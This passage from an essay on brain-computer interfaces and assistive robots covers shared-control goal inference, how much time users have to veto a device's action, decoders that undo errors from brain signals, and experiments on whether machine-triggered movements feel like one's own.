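In both Horvitz's rule and the game, her decision matters only as evidence of what is good for her, so a perfect predictor would have no reason to wait for it. A designer who thinks her decision also matters in itself could add a fixed penalty *k* for acting before she has decided, even if she turns out to want the result. Acting early would then be worthwhile only if *c* exceeded 10 × (1 − *p*) + *k*, and improving the decoder could not remove *k*. The designer could make *k* smaller when she has less left to decide.

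### Inferring a goal from the user's steering

Most assistive arms can give partial help, rather than only doing nothing or doing everything. Under shared control, the device combines the user's input with an estimate of her goal and updates both many times a second. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) sets out the general method.

The device starts with a list of possible goals, such as the cup and a glass of water, and a probability for each. It also needs a model of how a person would steer towards each of them. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people steer fairly efficiently, so that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. After each input, the device updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

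*P*(goal | inputs) = *P*(inputs | goal) × *P*(goal) / *P*(inputs)

where *P*(inputs) is the sum of *P*(inputs | goal) × *P*(goal) over every goal on the list.

Suppose the hand has moved 20 centimetres straight towards the cup. The cup is now 40 centimetres away and the glass 30, so a device that always chose the nearest object would choose the glass. The direct route from the starting point to the glass was 35 centimetres, but going there now would make the whole journey 50, a detour of 15 centimetres. If every 10 centimetres of detour makes a path about 2.7 times less likely, the movement so far is about 4.5 times less likely for someone who wants the glass than for someone who wants the cup. If both goals were equally likely at the start, the cup's probability is now 0.82. Another 10 centimetres straight towards it raises that to about 0.94, past the threshold of 0.91.

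Dragan and Srinivasa compared the two methods on recordings of real users. The method that accounted for the starting point identified the right object for far more of each movement than the nearest-object method did. Part of that advantage came from the study's design, because the right object was always the farther one.

The device then blends its own command with the user's:

command = (1 − *α*) × *U* + *α* × *P*

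Here *U* is the movement the user asks for, *P* is the movement the device predicts she wants, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the device's share. If she steers towards a point 4 centimetres to the right of the cup's centre and the device aims for the centre, an *α* of 0.5 sends the hand 2 centimetres to the right of the centre. *α* usually rises with the device's confidence. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, confidence rose as the hand approached the predicted object.

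One study compared two ways for a robot to adjust its help to its confidence in the predicted goal. Under "timid" assistance, the robot's share of control grew gradually but never became complete, while under "aggressive" assistance the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold. Eight students each used body movements to steer a robot arm and grasp one of two objects. In half the tasks, the experimenters told the robot which object the student wanted. In the other half, the robot assumed the student wanted the nearer object, which was always the wrong one.

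Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds. Aggressive help was faster when the task was hard and the prediction right, but much slower when the prediction was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. This gives an action threshold of about 0.84, estimated from behaviour instead of assumed payoffs, and implies that a wrong takeover lost roughly five times as much time as a correct one saved. The threshold accounts only for time, so a robot holding a hot drink would need a higher one. It is also based on only eight students, all able-bodied.

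When the robot headed for the wrong object, the students quickly steered against it, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them. This is an advantage over the early arm, which has no steering to learn from before the woman decides. But it only works if the user can steer hard enough for the device to register the correction. In a later version of the work, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user, the same two quantities that matter in the off-switch game.

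### Helping before the goal is clear

A device does not have to identify one goal before it helps. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, built an arm that scores each possible movement separately for every goal and weights the scores by the goals' probabilities:

score(movement) = Σ *P*(goal) × score(movement for that goal)

If the cup and the glass are both straight ahead, moving forward scores well whichever one she wants, so the arm can start immediately, before the system has picked one. The scoring also includes a penalty for departing from the user's command, which plays a similar role to the cost *k*. The penalty makes the arm less likely to move without her, but does not prevent it. With no input from her, the arm still moved to the position that best served the goals the system rated as likely.

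A user who changes her mind and stops steering has therefore not signaled the arm to stop. Javdani and colleagues chose the robot's movements on the assumption that the user would give no further input and the robot would finish the task alone. That assumption makes sense for someone who finds steering tiring, but would not suit someone who stops because she no longer wants the object.

Javdani and colleagues did avoid one source of false confidence by having the arm update its probabilities only from the user's inputs, never from its own movements. Otherwise, once the arm started moving the hand towards the cup, it would count that movement as evidence that she wanted the cup, and would move there with growing confidence.

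Ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, with this system and with a blending system based on Dragan and Srinivasa's. They finished faster and gave less input with the new system, but reported feeling more in control with the blending system. On average they also tended to prefer blending, though not by a statistically significant margin. Those who liked the new system let it do most of the task and corrected it occasionally, while those who preferred blending often steered against the new system.

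*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes systems in which a particular brain state triggers a complete, pre-programmed action. These systems can outperform direct control by brain signals, but users preferred to have more control. According to the review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), badly calibrated assistance can add to users' frustration, and the lack of standard tests makes it hard to compare systems.

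### AI copilots and unexpected goals

*Brain-computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, by Lee and colleagues (2025), describes the best-known recent example of shared control with brain signals. UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) gives the main results. Four people took part, one of them paralysed from the waist down. Each wore an EEG cap, and a decoder turned the signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. An AI system used a camera to track these movements, inferred what the person was trying to do, and helped them do it.

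In the cursor task, participants had to reach eight targets and hold the cursor on each for at least half a second. In the other task, they used the arm to move four blocks to designated places on a table. All four participants were significantly faster at both tasks with the copilot. The paralysed participant finished the arm task in about six and a half minutes with the copilot, but could not complete it unaided. According to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, the copilot improved his performance almost fourfold.

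These are large gains for a system that needs no surgery, but the evidence comes from a small study with one paralysed participant, who could presumably still use his hands. Eduardo Fernández, a biomedical engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), calls it a preliminary proof of concept and points out that the tasks did not simulate daily life. He also writes that the copilot reduces mental effort without taking control away from the user, which may be true, but faster times cannot establish it.

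A better test would have the user pursue a goal the copilot does not expect. UCLA Samueli Newsroom reports no such test, and participants in both tasks received their goals in advance. In the University of Illinois's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), one of the researchers says that models that generalise better could greatly expand the copilot's ability to infer intent, which suggests that unfamiliar goals are a weakness of the present version.

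Goal inference could go wrong when the person's real goal is not on the arm's list, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals that are. Suppose the woman is reaching for her spectacles, which are on the table just behind the cup, and the list contains only the cup and the glass. Moving towards the spectacles also brings the arm closer to the cup, so the probability it assigns to the cup keeps rising. If its share of the steering grows with that probability, it will resist her most strongly just as she tries to go past the cup.

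Adding the spectacles to the list helps only a little. Dragan and Srinivasa found that when two objects are in line, their method cannot distinguish between them until the hand reaches the nearer one, and that a slight wobble makes it favour the farther one. Engineers could add "something else" or "nothing" as a goal, but they would then need a model of how people move in those cases, and almost any movement would be consistent with it.

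A newer system avoids part of the problem by having the user choose each step. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface in which the user selects an object by looking at it and controls the action by imagining a movement, guided by labels such as "Place" and "Use" in her field of view. Eighteen healthy participants used it to take a drink, open a drawer and operate an oven, and rated its usability as good. The robot still carries out the movements, but it has much less to predict. The user can select an unexpected object if the system recognises it, but she may still be unable to choose an action that has no label. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the interface with the people it is meant for.

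### A cursor whose users did not know they were steering it

In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) tested a cursor that took no commands from the user. Participants watched it jump around a grid that contained a target. The jumps were random at first. Jumps away from the target evoked a different brain response from jumps towards it, and a decoder detected the difference in the EEG. When the decoder classified a jump as towards the target, the program made further jumps in that direction more likely. The cursor homed in on the target, although the participants did not know that they were influencing it.

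A low threshold makes sense here because a wrong jump does little harm beyond requiring another jump. If a right move is worth 1 and a wrong move −1, a probability of being right just above 0.5 is enough to justify moving. Each jump also produces a new brain response, so the program learns from its mistakes. The same method would be reckless for an arm holding a hot drink, because the arm would have to start spilling the drink before the program could detect the user's objection.

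Within the experiment, the cursor meets the tracking condition for meaningful human control quite well. It moved towards the target because the participants wanted it to go there, and it would have moved elsewhere if they had wanted a different target. But they never decided to move it, and because they did not know they were steering it, they had no reason to try to stop. The experimenters, who understood the system, would have to be the ones who satisfy the tracing condition.

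### Exoskeletons that have to move first

The difficulty in assisting balance is responding quickly enough. Beck and colleagues (2023) found that powered ankle exoskeletons improve standing balance only if they respond faster than the body does. *More isn't always better* (Kim, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026), which Beck co-wrote, restates this finding for healthy young adults and examines how hard the device should push. Ten people stood on a platform that suddenly slid backwards by 15 centimetres. When sensors in the exoskeleton boots detected the slide, motors pushed the front of the feet down. The push peaked 50 milliseconds later and was over by 200 milliseconds.

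Without help from the motors, the body's earliest corrective response came after about 107 milliseconds, and a later one, which probably involves the cortex, came after about 196. A device that waited for the wearer to decide would therefore act too late to help. It doesn't need to read her brain, because its sensors detect the slide directly and someone trying to stand still almost certainly wants to stay upright. With *p* close to 1 and delay so harmful, the rule strongly favours acting first. Exoskeletons don't always need to act this quickly. When the aim is to save energy while walking, the best push comes about 100 milliseconds after the body's own.

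Predicting the goal correctly did not guarantee that the device helped. A gentle push reduced how far people swayed by an average of 7%, and everyone benefited. Doubling the force helped five people more, made no difference to three and made two worse. People with better balance tended to gain less from the stronger push, possibly because it interfered with their well-practised reactions, but with only ten participants the trend was not statistically significant. In Horvitz's terms, the value of acting on a correctly predicted goal varied from person to person, so a device that relied on the average would have misjudged some of them.

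The goal was also unusually clear because Kim and colleagues told participants to keep their balance and discarded trials in which someone took a step. Outside the laboratory, stepping is often a sensible way to avoid a fall. A boot that pushes the toes down within 50 milliseconds of a slip could then help its wearer stand still just when she needs to move her foot.

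## The time left to stop or undo an action

The exoskeleton boots had finished pushing before their wearers could stop them. The woman with the coffee has more time, because her arm takes two seconds to reach the cup. Whether she can use that time depends on how quickly she can change her mind and how quickly the arm can detect the change.

### A duel over a button

Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) measured how late people can cancel a movement they have begun to prepare. Ten people each had a button on the floor and watched a light on a screen. They won a point by pressing the button while the light was green, and lost one by pressing it after a computer had turned the light red. In the first stage, the light turned red at random moments. The researchers used the EEG from that stage to train a decoder to predict movements, and in the next two stages the decoder turned the light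 red whenever it detected a readiness potential. Electrodes on the calf showed when the leg muscle became active.

When the red lights were random, people pressed while the light was green in about two thirds of trials. When the decoder controlled the light, they did so in only one third. In roughly 20% of trials they pressed after the light had turned red, and in 15% the calf muscle tensed but they stopped before pressing. In the remaining trials, close to a third, the light turned red and the calf muscle did not tense.

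Those last trials are ambiguous. The decoder may have detected a movement early enough for the person to cancel it before any muscle became active, or it may have raised a false alarm. To find out, the researchers had the computer record its predictions but leave the light green in 40% of the trials in the later stages. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, so the decoder could sometimes predict a movement that early. But when the light did turn red that early, people hardly ever moved, which suggests that they had been about to move and cancelled. The EEG in the ambiguous trials also showed a second sign of motor preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms that has a different source from the readiness potential. This sign was absent when the red lights came at random. At least some of the ambiguous trials were therefore real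 cancellations.

Blankertz and colleagues put the "point of no return" at about 200 milliseconds before the muscle becomes active. If the light turned red before then, people could avoid moving at all. If it turned red a little later, they started to move but could often stop before reaching the button. The shift between these outcomes was gradual, and the limit probably varies from one movement to the next.

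Seeing the red light and reacting to it must have taken up part of the 200 milliseconds. Someone who changes her mind unprompted does not have to react to a light, so she may be able to stop later. According to Lavazza (2016), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, Libet thought people had about 150 milliseconds to consciously veto a movement and could stop it until the last 50 milliseconds before it began.

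The duel gives less guidance about stopping a machine, because the participants were stopping their own legs and the decoder controlled only a light. If the decoder had pressed the button itself, it would have done so even on the early predictions, when people could still cancel, and keeping their legs still would not have prevented the press. Blankertz and colleagues conclude that "no critical actions should be triggered in this way", because the device gains time by removing the person's last opportunity to reconsider. The participants also had very little to reconsider, since they knew in advance that red meant stop, whereas the woman at breakfast has to work out for herself whether the arm is doing something she wants.

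The brain also seems to help people stop their own mistaken actions. Pfister (2025), in *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips*, found that people cut their wrong responses short, and that the size and timing of the brain's error response varied with how long the wrong response lasted. Pfister interprets this as the brain cancelling a slip while it is still under way. A robotic arm has no connection to its user's error response unless engineers build one.

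### How long a veto takes

To stop the arm, the woman has to notice what it is doing, decide to stop it, and get a stop command through to it. Call these times *N*, *D* and *S*, where *S* includes the time the arm takes to halt. If the effect becomes final at a time *F* after the arm starts, she can veto the action only if

*N* + *D* + *S* < *F*

Suppose, for illustration, that she needs 0.3 seconds to notice, 0.3 to decide and 0.5 to get the command through, a total of 1.1 seconds. The table applies this total to three actions, also with illustrative values for *F*.

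| Action | Effect is final after | Time to spare | Warning she would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotic arm closes on a cup | 2 seconds | 0.9 seconds | None |
| A speech device says a short word | 0.4 seconds | None | 0.7 seconds |
| A gun fires | 0.01 seconds | None | About 1.1 seconds |

A better decoder would not give the user time to stop a spoken word or a gunshot. Even if the device instantly registered the user's stop command, the user would need 0.6 seconds to notice the action and decide to stop it. By then, the listener has heard the word and the bullet has left the barrel. A weapon that fires on a soldier's brain response therefore leaves no time for a veto unless it gives a warning first.

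The arm's 0.9 seconds to spare can also easily disappear. If the woman is reading the newspaper and takes 1.5 seconds to notice the arm, the total rises to 2.3 seconds and the hand has already closed. The 0.3 seconds for deciding is also enough only if she knows what she wants, but the arm starts early, while she is still making up her mind. After subtracting the time to notice and the time to stop, she has 1.2 seconds to decide whether to have coffee. If she needs longer, the arm will pick up the cup anyway. If the arm never rechecks its target, like Li and colleagues' simulated robot, *S* is infinite and a slower arm would not help.

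Engineers can shorten *S* by requiring less certainty for stopping than for starting. Suppose an unnecessary halt lowers her utility by 0.3, on the scale where a wanted coffee is worth 1, and halting an unwanted reach prevents a loss of 10. Horvitz's rule then gives a threshold of 0.3/(0.3 + 10), or about 0.03, so the arm should halt if there is at least about a 3% chance that she means it to. An arm this cautious would halt often, and halting is sometimes dangerous, for example when the arm is tilting a full cup towards her mouth.

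### Designs that leave time to stop

The main designs differ in what they cost the user and in what happens if she does nothing:

| Design | Cost in speed | Cost in effort | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in delay | Every action starts late | Little | The action goes ahead |
| Preview | Little, unless combined with a delay | She checks each proposed action | The action goes ahead |
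| Hold to continue | False halts when the decoder misses her signal | She keeps up a signal throughout | The action stops |
| Separate stop command | Little, apart from false stops | She stays alert and has one fewer command for other uses | The action goes ahead |
| Automatic undo | Time lost to wrong reversals | Very little | The device may reverse the action, depending on her brain's response |

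A built-in delay is useful on its own when the user gave the command deliberately, because she knows what is coming and can reconsider. It is much less useful when the device acts on a prediction, because she may not know there is anything to cancel. The device then also needs a preview, such as a light on the cup or a word on a screen. A 1.1-second warning would more than cancel the arm's 300-millisecond head start, since it is almost four times as long. Speech could be easier to protect, because a device could delay the whole stream by 0.7 seconds without reducing the number of words per minute. But the user would still have to check each word while composing the next, and her conversation partners would probably talk over her more often.

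With a hold-to-continue signal, the arm moves only while the user keeps doing something deliberate, such as imagining a squeeze. Decoders sometimes miss the signal. Suppose the arm checks for it ten times a second and misses it 5% of the time. The chance of detecting it at all 20 checks in a two-second reach is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so nearly two reaches in three would halt at least once. If the arm halts only after three misses in a row, the figure falls to about one reach in 500, but the arm takes another 0.2 seconds to respond to a real stop. In practice, misses are likely to cluster when the user is tired or distracted, so unwanted halts under the three-miss rule would be more frequent than this.

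This design could suit the early arm if it required the signal only before the hand closes. The arm would start at once, based on its prediction. If she decided 300 milliseconds later and her signal took half a second to arrive, the arm would receive it after 0.8 seconds, well before reaching the cup, and would lose no time. If she never decided, the arm would wait beside the cup, whereas with a stop command it would carry on unless she acted.

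A separate stop command is the most familiar design, but it is hard to provide for people who can give only a few commands. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* (2020) explains why for devices controlled by imagined movements. An extra button or muscle switch requires abilities that many users have lost. A decoder can usually distinguish only a few imagined movements, so reserving one for "undo" leaves fewer for other commands. Adding another movement makes the decoder less accurate, which creates more errors to undo.

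The user can instead correct mistakes through the main decoder, for example by selecting backspace, but the decoder can get those corrections wrong too. Suppose she is typing and each selection, including backspace, is right with probability *q*. A right selection brings her one step closer to the finished text and a wrong one puts her one step further away, so she advances by 2*q* − 1 steps per selection on average. On average, she needs 1.25 selections per letter at 90% accuracy and 2.5 at 70%, and she makes no progress at 50%.

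### Undo from the brain's error response

When a device does something its user did not intend, her brain responds within a fraction of a second. *Errare machinale est*, a 2014 review, describes how decoders can detect this response after a single event and how a system can use it to stop a wrong command or undo its outcome. The user does not have to do anything, and she does not have to reserve one of her commands for cancelling errors.

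Researchers have looked for usable error signals in people with brain implants. In *Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues (2018) wanted to spare users the slow and frustrating work of correcting errors by hand. In *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex*, Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues (2025) found error signals in the speech area of the motor cortex and used them to identify a speech device's mistakes with up to 86% accuracy. Users recognise a mistake only when they see or hear the output, so the signal comes too late to stop a word that is spoken immediately, but it could stop one that the device first displays as text.

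Paul Weger and colleagues added automatic undo to a racing game in *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface* (Nature Communications, November 2026). The ten players had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains for medical monitoring. *When a brain interface should undo a command* (2026), from the newsletter BCI, Decoded, explains that they changed lanes by making real grasping movements, and that the system sometimes changed lanes when they had not meant it to. According to the study's abstract, a burst of activity then appeared in the anterior insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex, and spread to the prefrontal cortex. In an analysis of the recordings after the games, signals from the anterior insula distinguished unwanted lane changes from intended ones with up to 93% accuracy.

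To correct errors live, Weger and colleagues trained a decoder for each player on the first second after a lane change and adjusted it to reduce false alarms. The decoders caught about 75% of the unwanted lane changes and wrongly flagged about 5% of the intended ones. Two of the ten people played with live correction, which returned the car to its original lane when the decoder detected an error. The two players' combined results improved, but the benefit was unequal.

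The game suited this method well because players had three to four seconds to react to an obstacle, so a correction more than a second late was still useful. Returning to the old lane also repaired the mistake completely, whereas the woman's arm could put the cup back on the table but could not undo a coffee spill. The system could reverse a lane change the player had not wanted, but it did nothing when the player wanted to change lanes and the car stayed put.

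### When undo adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a device carries out 1,000 commands and gets 5% of them wrong. A checker that catches 70% of the errors fixes 35 of the 50. If it also wrongly reverses 5% of the 950 correct commands, it adds about 48 new errors. The user ends up with about 63 wrong commands, compared with 50 without the checker.

BCI, Decoded gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of commands that are wrong at first, *t* the share of errors the checker catches and *f* the share of good commands it reverses, the share that is wrong at the end is

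*p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

and the checker reduces the number of errors only if

*p* > *f* / (*t* + *f*)

At these rates, the checker breaks even when the device gets 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7%, of commands wrong. If the device gets 10% wrong, the checker repairs 70 of every 1,000 commands and spoils 45. At 1%, it repairs 7 and spoils about 50. After an engineer improves the main decoder, keeping the old checker can therefore cause more errors than removing it.

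This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is wrong when the arm is handling hot coffee. Suppose a missed reach does one unit of harm and an unwanted reach does ten. The checker is then useful even at a 1% error rate, because the 7 repairs prevent 70 units of harm and the 50 spoiled reaches cause only 50. This assumes the checker stops the arm before anything spills. The arm would also turn back on one wanted reach in 20 for no apparent reason, which might bother the woman more than these totals reflect.

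A device does not have to use the checker every time. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) points out that EEG can improve a system's predictions on average and still make individual ones worse, so a system should estimate its value case by case. Suppose the main decoder can flag doubtful commands. It flags 200 of the 1,000 commands, and these contain 40 of the errors, while the other 800 contain only 10. If the checker examines only the flagged commands, it corrects 28 wrong ones and spoils 8 correct ones, leaving 30 wrong commands out of 1,000, compared with 63 when it examined every command.

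Another way to limit the damage is to respond more gently. In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (2026), Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues damped the device's response when brain activity suggested an error, rather than actively correcting it, because a correction in the wrong direction could make the error worse. A false alarm then slows the user somewhat but does not send her the wrong way. Their detector needed recalibrating every day, which would be a considerable burden at home.

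Reversal is also a poor remedy when there are more than two options. If the arm brings coffee and the woman wanted her spectacles, putting the cup back leaves her without them. *Neural Value Alignment*, a study published in August 2026, looked for more information in the error response. According to KAIST, the South Korean university that led the study, researchers recorded people's EEG as they watched an AI system perform tasks. The signals differed depending on whether the system had misunderstood the goal or had chosen an unexpected way of reaching it. An arm that could distinguish these signals would look for a new goal in the first case and change only its method in the second. In simulations, a system that used both signals adapted faster than one that used either alone, including when the person's goal suddenly changed. The simulations do not establish how well a robot would perform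 with live signals in everyday use.

All of these systems depend on the user having an intention that the device can get wrong. The players in Weger and colleagues' study knew which lane they wanted to be in. But the woman has not decided whether she wants the coffee when the arm starts to move, so her brain may have no intention to compare the movement with. Her brain might respond because the movement surprised her, even if she would have been glad of the coffee. Or it might not respond, because she half wanted the coffee or has grown used to the arm moving before she decides.

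Automatic undo is not quite a veto, since a veto is something the person does. An arm that starts on one involuntary signal from its user and turns back on another could reach for a cup and withdraw before the user has decided anything. *BCI, Decoded* recommends giving users a way to override an unwanted correction, but they would first have to notice the reversal and would then need time to override it.

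## Feeling in control when the machine moves first

Even if the woman could not have stopped the arm, she may feel that she reached for the coffee herself. She knows better than anyone what the reach felt like, but that feeling does not prove she was in control. To test this feeling of control, researchers have used electric current to move people's fingers slightly before they would have moved them on their own.

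### Where the feeling comes from

The most widely used theory of the sense of agency is the comparator model. When a person moves on purpose, her brain predicts how the movement will feel and what it will cause, then compares the prediction with what she sees, hears and feels. If they match, she feels that she did it. *Sense of Agency in Closed-loop Muscle Stimulation* (Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann, 2024) gives the example of pressing a piano key, where the player expects her finger to move a certain way and then expects to hear a certain note. If a machine pushed her finger down without warning, her brain would have made no prediction, and the movement would not feel like hers.

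The model also implies that the feeling can be wrong. If the machine pushes her finger at about the moment she was going to press the key, the prediction and the feedback will nearly match, even though the machine caused the movement.

Other theories give more weight to what people infer afterwards. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people feel they caused an event if they thought of it just beforehand, the event fits what they had in mind, and nothing else seems to have caused it. The early arm could meet all three conditions. The woman was thinking about coffee, the arm brought coffee, and once she is used to the arm she may stop seeing it as a separate cause.

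People can even believe they control something they do not control at all. In *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand* (2015), researchers showed people a virtual third hand and led them to believe they were moving it through a BCI, which was fake. When something threatened the hand, participants' skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rose far more than when they knew they had no control over it. This response mainly indicates that people treat a hand as their own, but here it depended on a false belief about who was moving it.

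### Ratings and time estimates

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people to rate it. Their answers depend on the question, and most questions are about the movement or its result. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) argues that researchers have neglected a third experience, making the decision. The woman might say that she had moved the arm, but hesitate if asked whether she had decided to move it before it started moving.

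The other common measure relies on judgements of time. People who press a key and then hear a tone tend to judge the gap between the two as shorter than it was. Psychologists call this intentional binding because at first it seemed to require an intention. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* recounts that Patrick Haggard and colleagues found the gap seemed longer when magnetic stimulation of the brain caused the movement. Many researchers therefore came to use binding to measure agency without relying on people's opinions about their own control.

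The objection is that binding also occurs in people who only watch. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Keisuke Suzuki, Warrick Roseboom and colleagues used virtual reality to compare pressing a button with watching a virtual hand press it. The gap before the result seemed equally short in both cases, even though people reported more agency when they pressed the button themselves. On this view, events seem closer in time whenever the brain takes them to have a common cause. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), an account of the study by one of the researchers, concludes that binding might not reflect intentions at all.

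Later results conflict. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce the finding. In their first experiment, 26 people judged the gap to be 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button, and 335 when they watched a virtual hand press it. But Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, found no more binding when people moved voluntarily than when something else moved them. In a 2026 virtual-reality study, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, passive movements shortened the judged gap more than active ones did at the longer delays. A review of the evidence, *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), still describes binding as a reliable measure. Because the results are so mixed, binding is weak evidence that a person felt a particular movement was her own, and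 even weaker evidence that she controlled it.

### Moving a finger before its owner does

In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) wanted to speed up people's reactions while leaving them feeling in control. Twelve people watched a touchscreen and tapped it with their ring finger as soon as a target appeared. Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) of the forearm could make the same finger tap. The stimulation came at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target and 400 milliseconds after it, and vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling it caused. After each tap, participants rated their agency from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). Each person made 50 taps, for a total of 600 trials.

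Unaided, the participants took 267 milliseconds on average to tap. When the stimulation came at the same moment as the target, they hardly ever said the tap was their own, and the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds after the target, the average rating was 6.81, but the stimulation didn't make them any faster because they would normally have tapped by then.

Between these extremes, people could still feel that a tap was their own even when the machine was faster than they were. When the machine beat a person's usual reaction time by up to 80 milliseconds, ratings averaged 5.13 on a seven-point scale. When it was 160 milliseconds faster, they averaged 1.89. Ratings at the smaller gain varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.16, so people probably felt that some of these taps were completely their own and that others were not.

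Kasahara and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a curve to them. The formula in their paper has agency rising as the machine gains more time, which is the opposite of what they found, probably because the horizontal axis of their graph runs backwards. With the sign corrected, the curve is

*A* = 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*g* − *m*)))

Here *A* is the predicted agency score, *g* is the time gained in milliseconds, *k* = 0.017 sets how steeply agency falls, and *m* = 77.6 is the gain at which the score is one half. The formula gives 0.62 for a gain of 50 milliseconds, 0.49 for 80 and 0.20 for 160.

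Kasahara and colleagues recommend a gain of 80 milliseconds because it gives equal weight to speed and agency. But a score of 0.49 corresponds to a rating of about 4 out of 7, so at that setting people are, on average, undecided about whether they made the tap. The curve also fits individuals only roughly; one participant's midpoint was 128 milliseconds.

Afterwards, eight of the twelve said they felt in control of taps that the stimulation had helped cause. One said of the taps rated 7, "I did not notice that I was moved by the EMS", though on many of those trials the stimulation had moved the finger first.

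These people were partly right. They were trying to tap and would normally have done so a fraction of a second later, and Kasahara and colleagues note that people still pressed the screen after the stimulation had tapped it for them. Their mistake was to think that they had started the movement themselves, when the machine had started it.

### Intention without choice

In a second study, Kasahara and colleagues gave 12 new people the stimulation 160 milliseconds after the target appeared. The stimulation took about 40 milliseconds to produce a tap, so the finger touched the screen at about 200 milliseconds, compared with an expected 280 without help. When people were also trying to tap, they rated the tap as more their own doing than when the stimulation came as the target appeared, but less than when they tapped unaided. When they relaxed and let the same stimulation move the finger, the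 average rating fell to 1.1.

Good timing is therefore not enough to make a movement feel like one's own. Kasahara and colleagues conclude that the person must also intend to move. This is plausible, but people told to relax also knew from that instruction that the machine would cause any tap, so the study cannot separate the effect of having no intention from the effect of that knowledge.

People could also feel less control than they had. In another condition, they made every tap themselves while a harmless current made their skin tingle. They rated their agency at 6.4 on average, and Kasahara and colleagues suggest that the tingling alone made some of them doubt that they had moved the finger. Nancy Smith had a similar experience when the piano keys seemed to play themselves, although her own brain activity was driving them.

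No trial in either study offered a choice. Participants knew before the target appeared whether to tap and with which finger. The machine could change when they tapped, but it could not make them tap when they had decided not to. Kasahara and colleagues deliberately left choice out because people tend to rationalise their choices afterwards. The researchers think stimulation could even force a choice on someone who would later justify it as her own.

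That possibility matters more for the woman at breakfast than anything they measured. She hasn't decided whether she wants coffee when the arm starts moving. If she sees it move, decides she wants some, and later remembers having wanted it all along, she will rate the arm highly, even though its movement may have led her to that decision.

### Triggering the movement from the brain

A machine can use a target on a screen to estimate when a person will move. In everyday life people often move without such a cue, so Gehrke and colleagues tried to infer the timing from brain activity. They analysed data from ten people, who each did 75 trials in each of three conditions. In the first, they waited two or three seconds and then tapped a screen when they felt the urge. In the second, they kept still and muscle stimulation made them tap at times typical of their own taps. In the third, they again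 tapped when they felt the urge, but an EEG decoder triggered the stimulation when it detected a readiness potential.

The decoder measured how steeply the EEG signal had risen or fallen over the past second at around 11 places on the scalp. In tests on recorded data, it distinguished the second before a movement from a second of rest with an F1 score of 0.71. This score combines the share of the decoder's detections that are correct with the share of movements it detects. If the two shares were equal, each would be 71%.

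Even that overstates how well the decoder would perform live, because the researchers had used the known movement times to choose the test segments. During the experiment, the decoder made a new prediction ten times a second, and its threshold allowed false positives on 15% of the resting segments, so it must sometimes have moved people who were not about to tap. It also missed many taps, which people then completed unaided.

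A tone followed each tap, and participants estimated the delay. They underestimated it by an average of 161 milliseconds when they tapped alone, 162 when they worked with the decoder, and 135 in the passive condition, when the machine moved them. The differences were not statistically significant. If Gehrke and colleagues had left out the passive condition, the first two figures would have looked like evidence that the decoder preserved the sense of agency. *The sense of agency in near and far space*, a 2026 paper, argues that an underestimate counts as binding only in comparison with a suitable baseline.

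The ratings were more informative. People felt most in control when they tapped alone, least when the machine moved them, and in between when they worked with the decoder. Only this order is reliable, because the published differences are inconsistent. The gap between the highest and lowest conditions is 4.8 points, but the two smaller gaps, 3.1 and 2.9, add up to 6.0. Participants also rated each condition as a whole, so the decoder condition may have scored higher because the decoder often missed taps and did not act.

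In interviews, several people called the stimulation random. Estimates of how often it coincided with their own intention ranged from a few taps to 40% of taps. Some found it helpful when it coincided, but one felt "excluded from the decision to tap". Gehrke and colleagues describe their evidence for a preserved sense of agency as weak. They also could not check whether a given stimulation came before the person's decision, because they did not ask after each trial and had no other record of when people decided.

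### Waiting for the muscle

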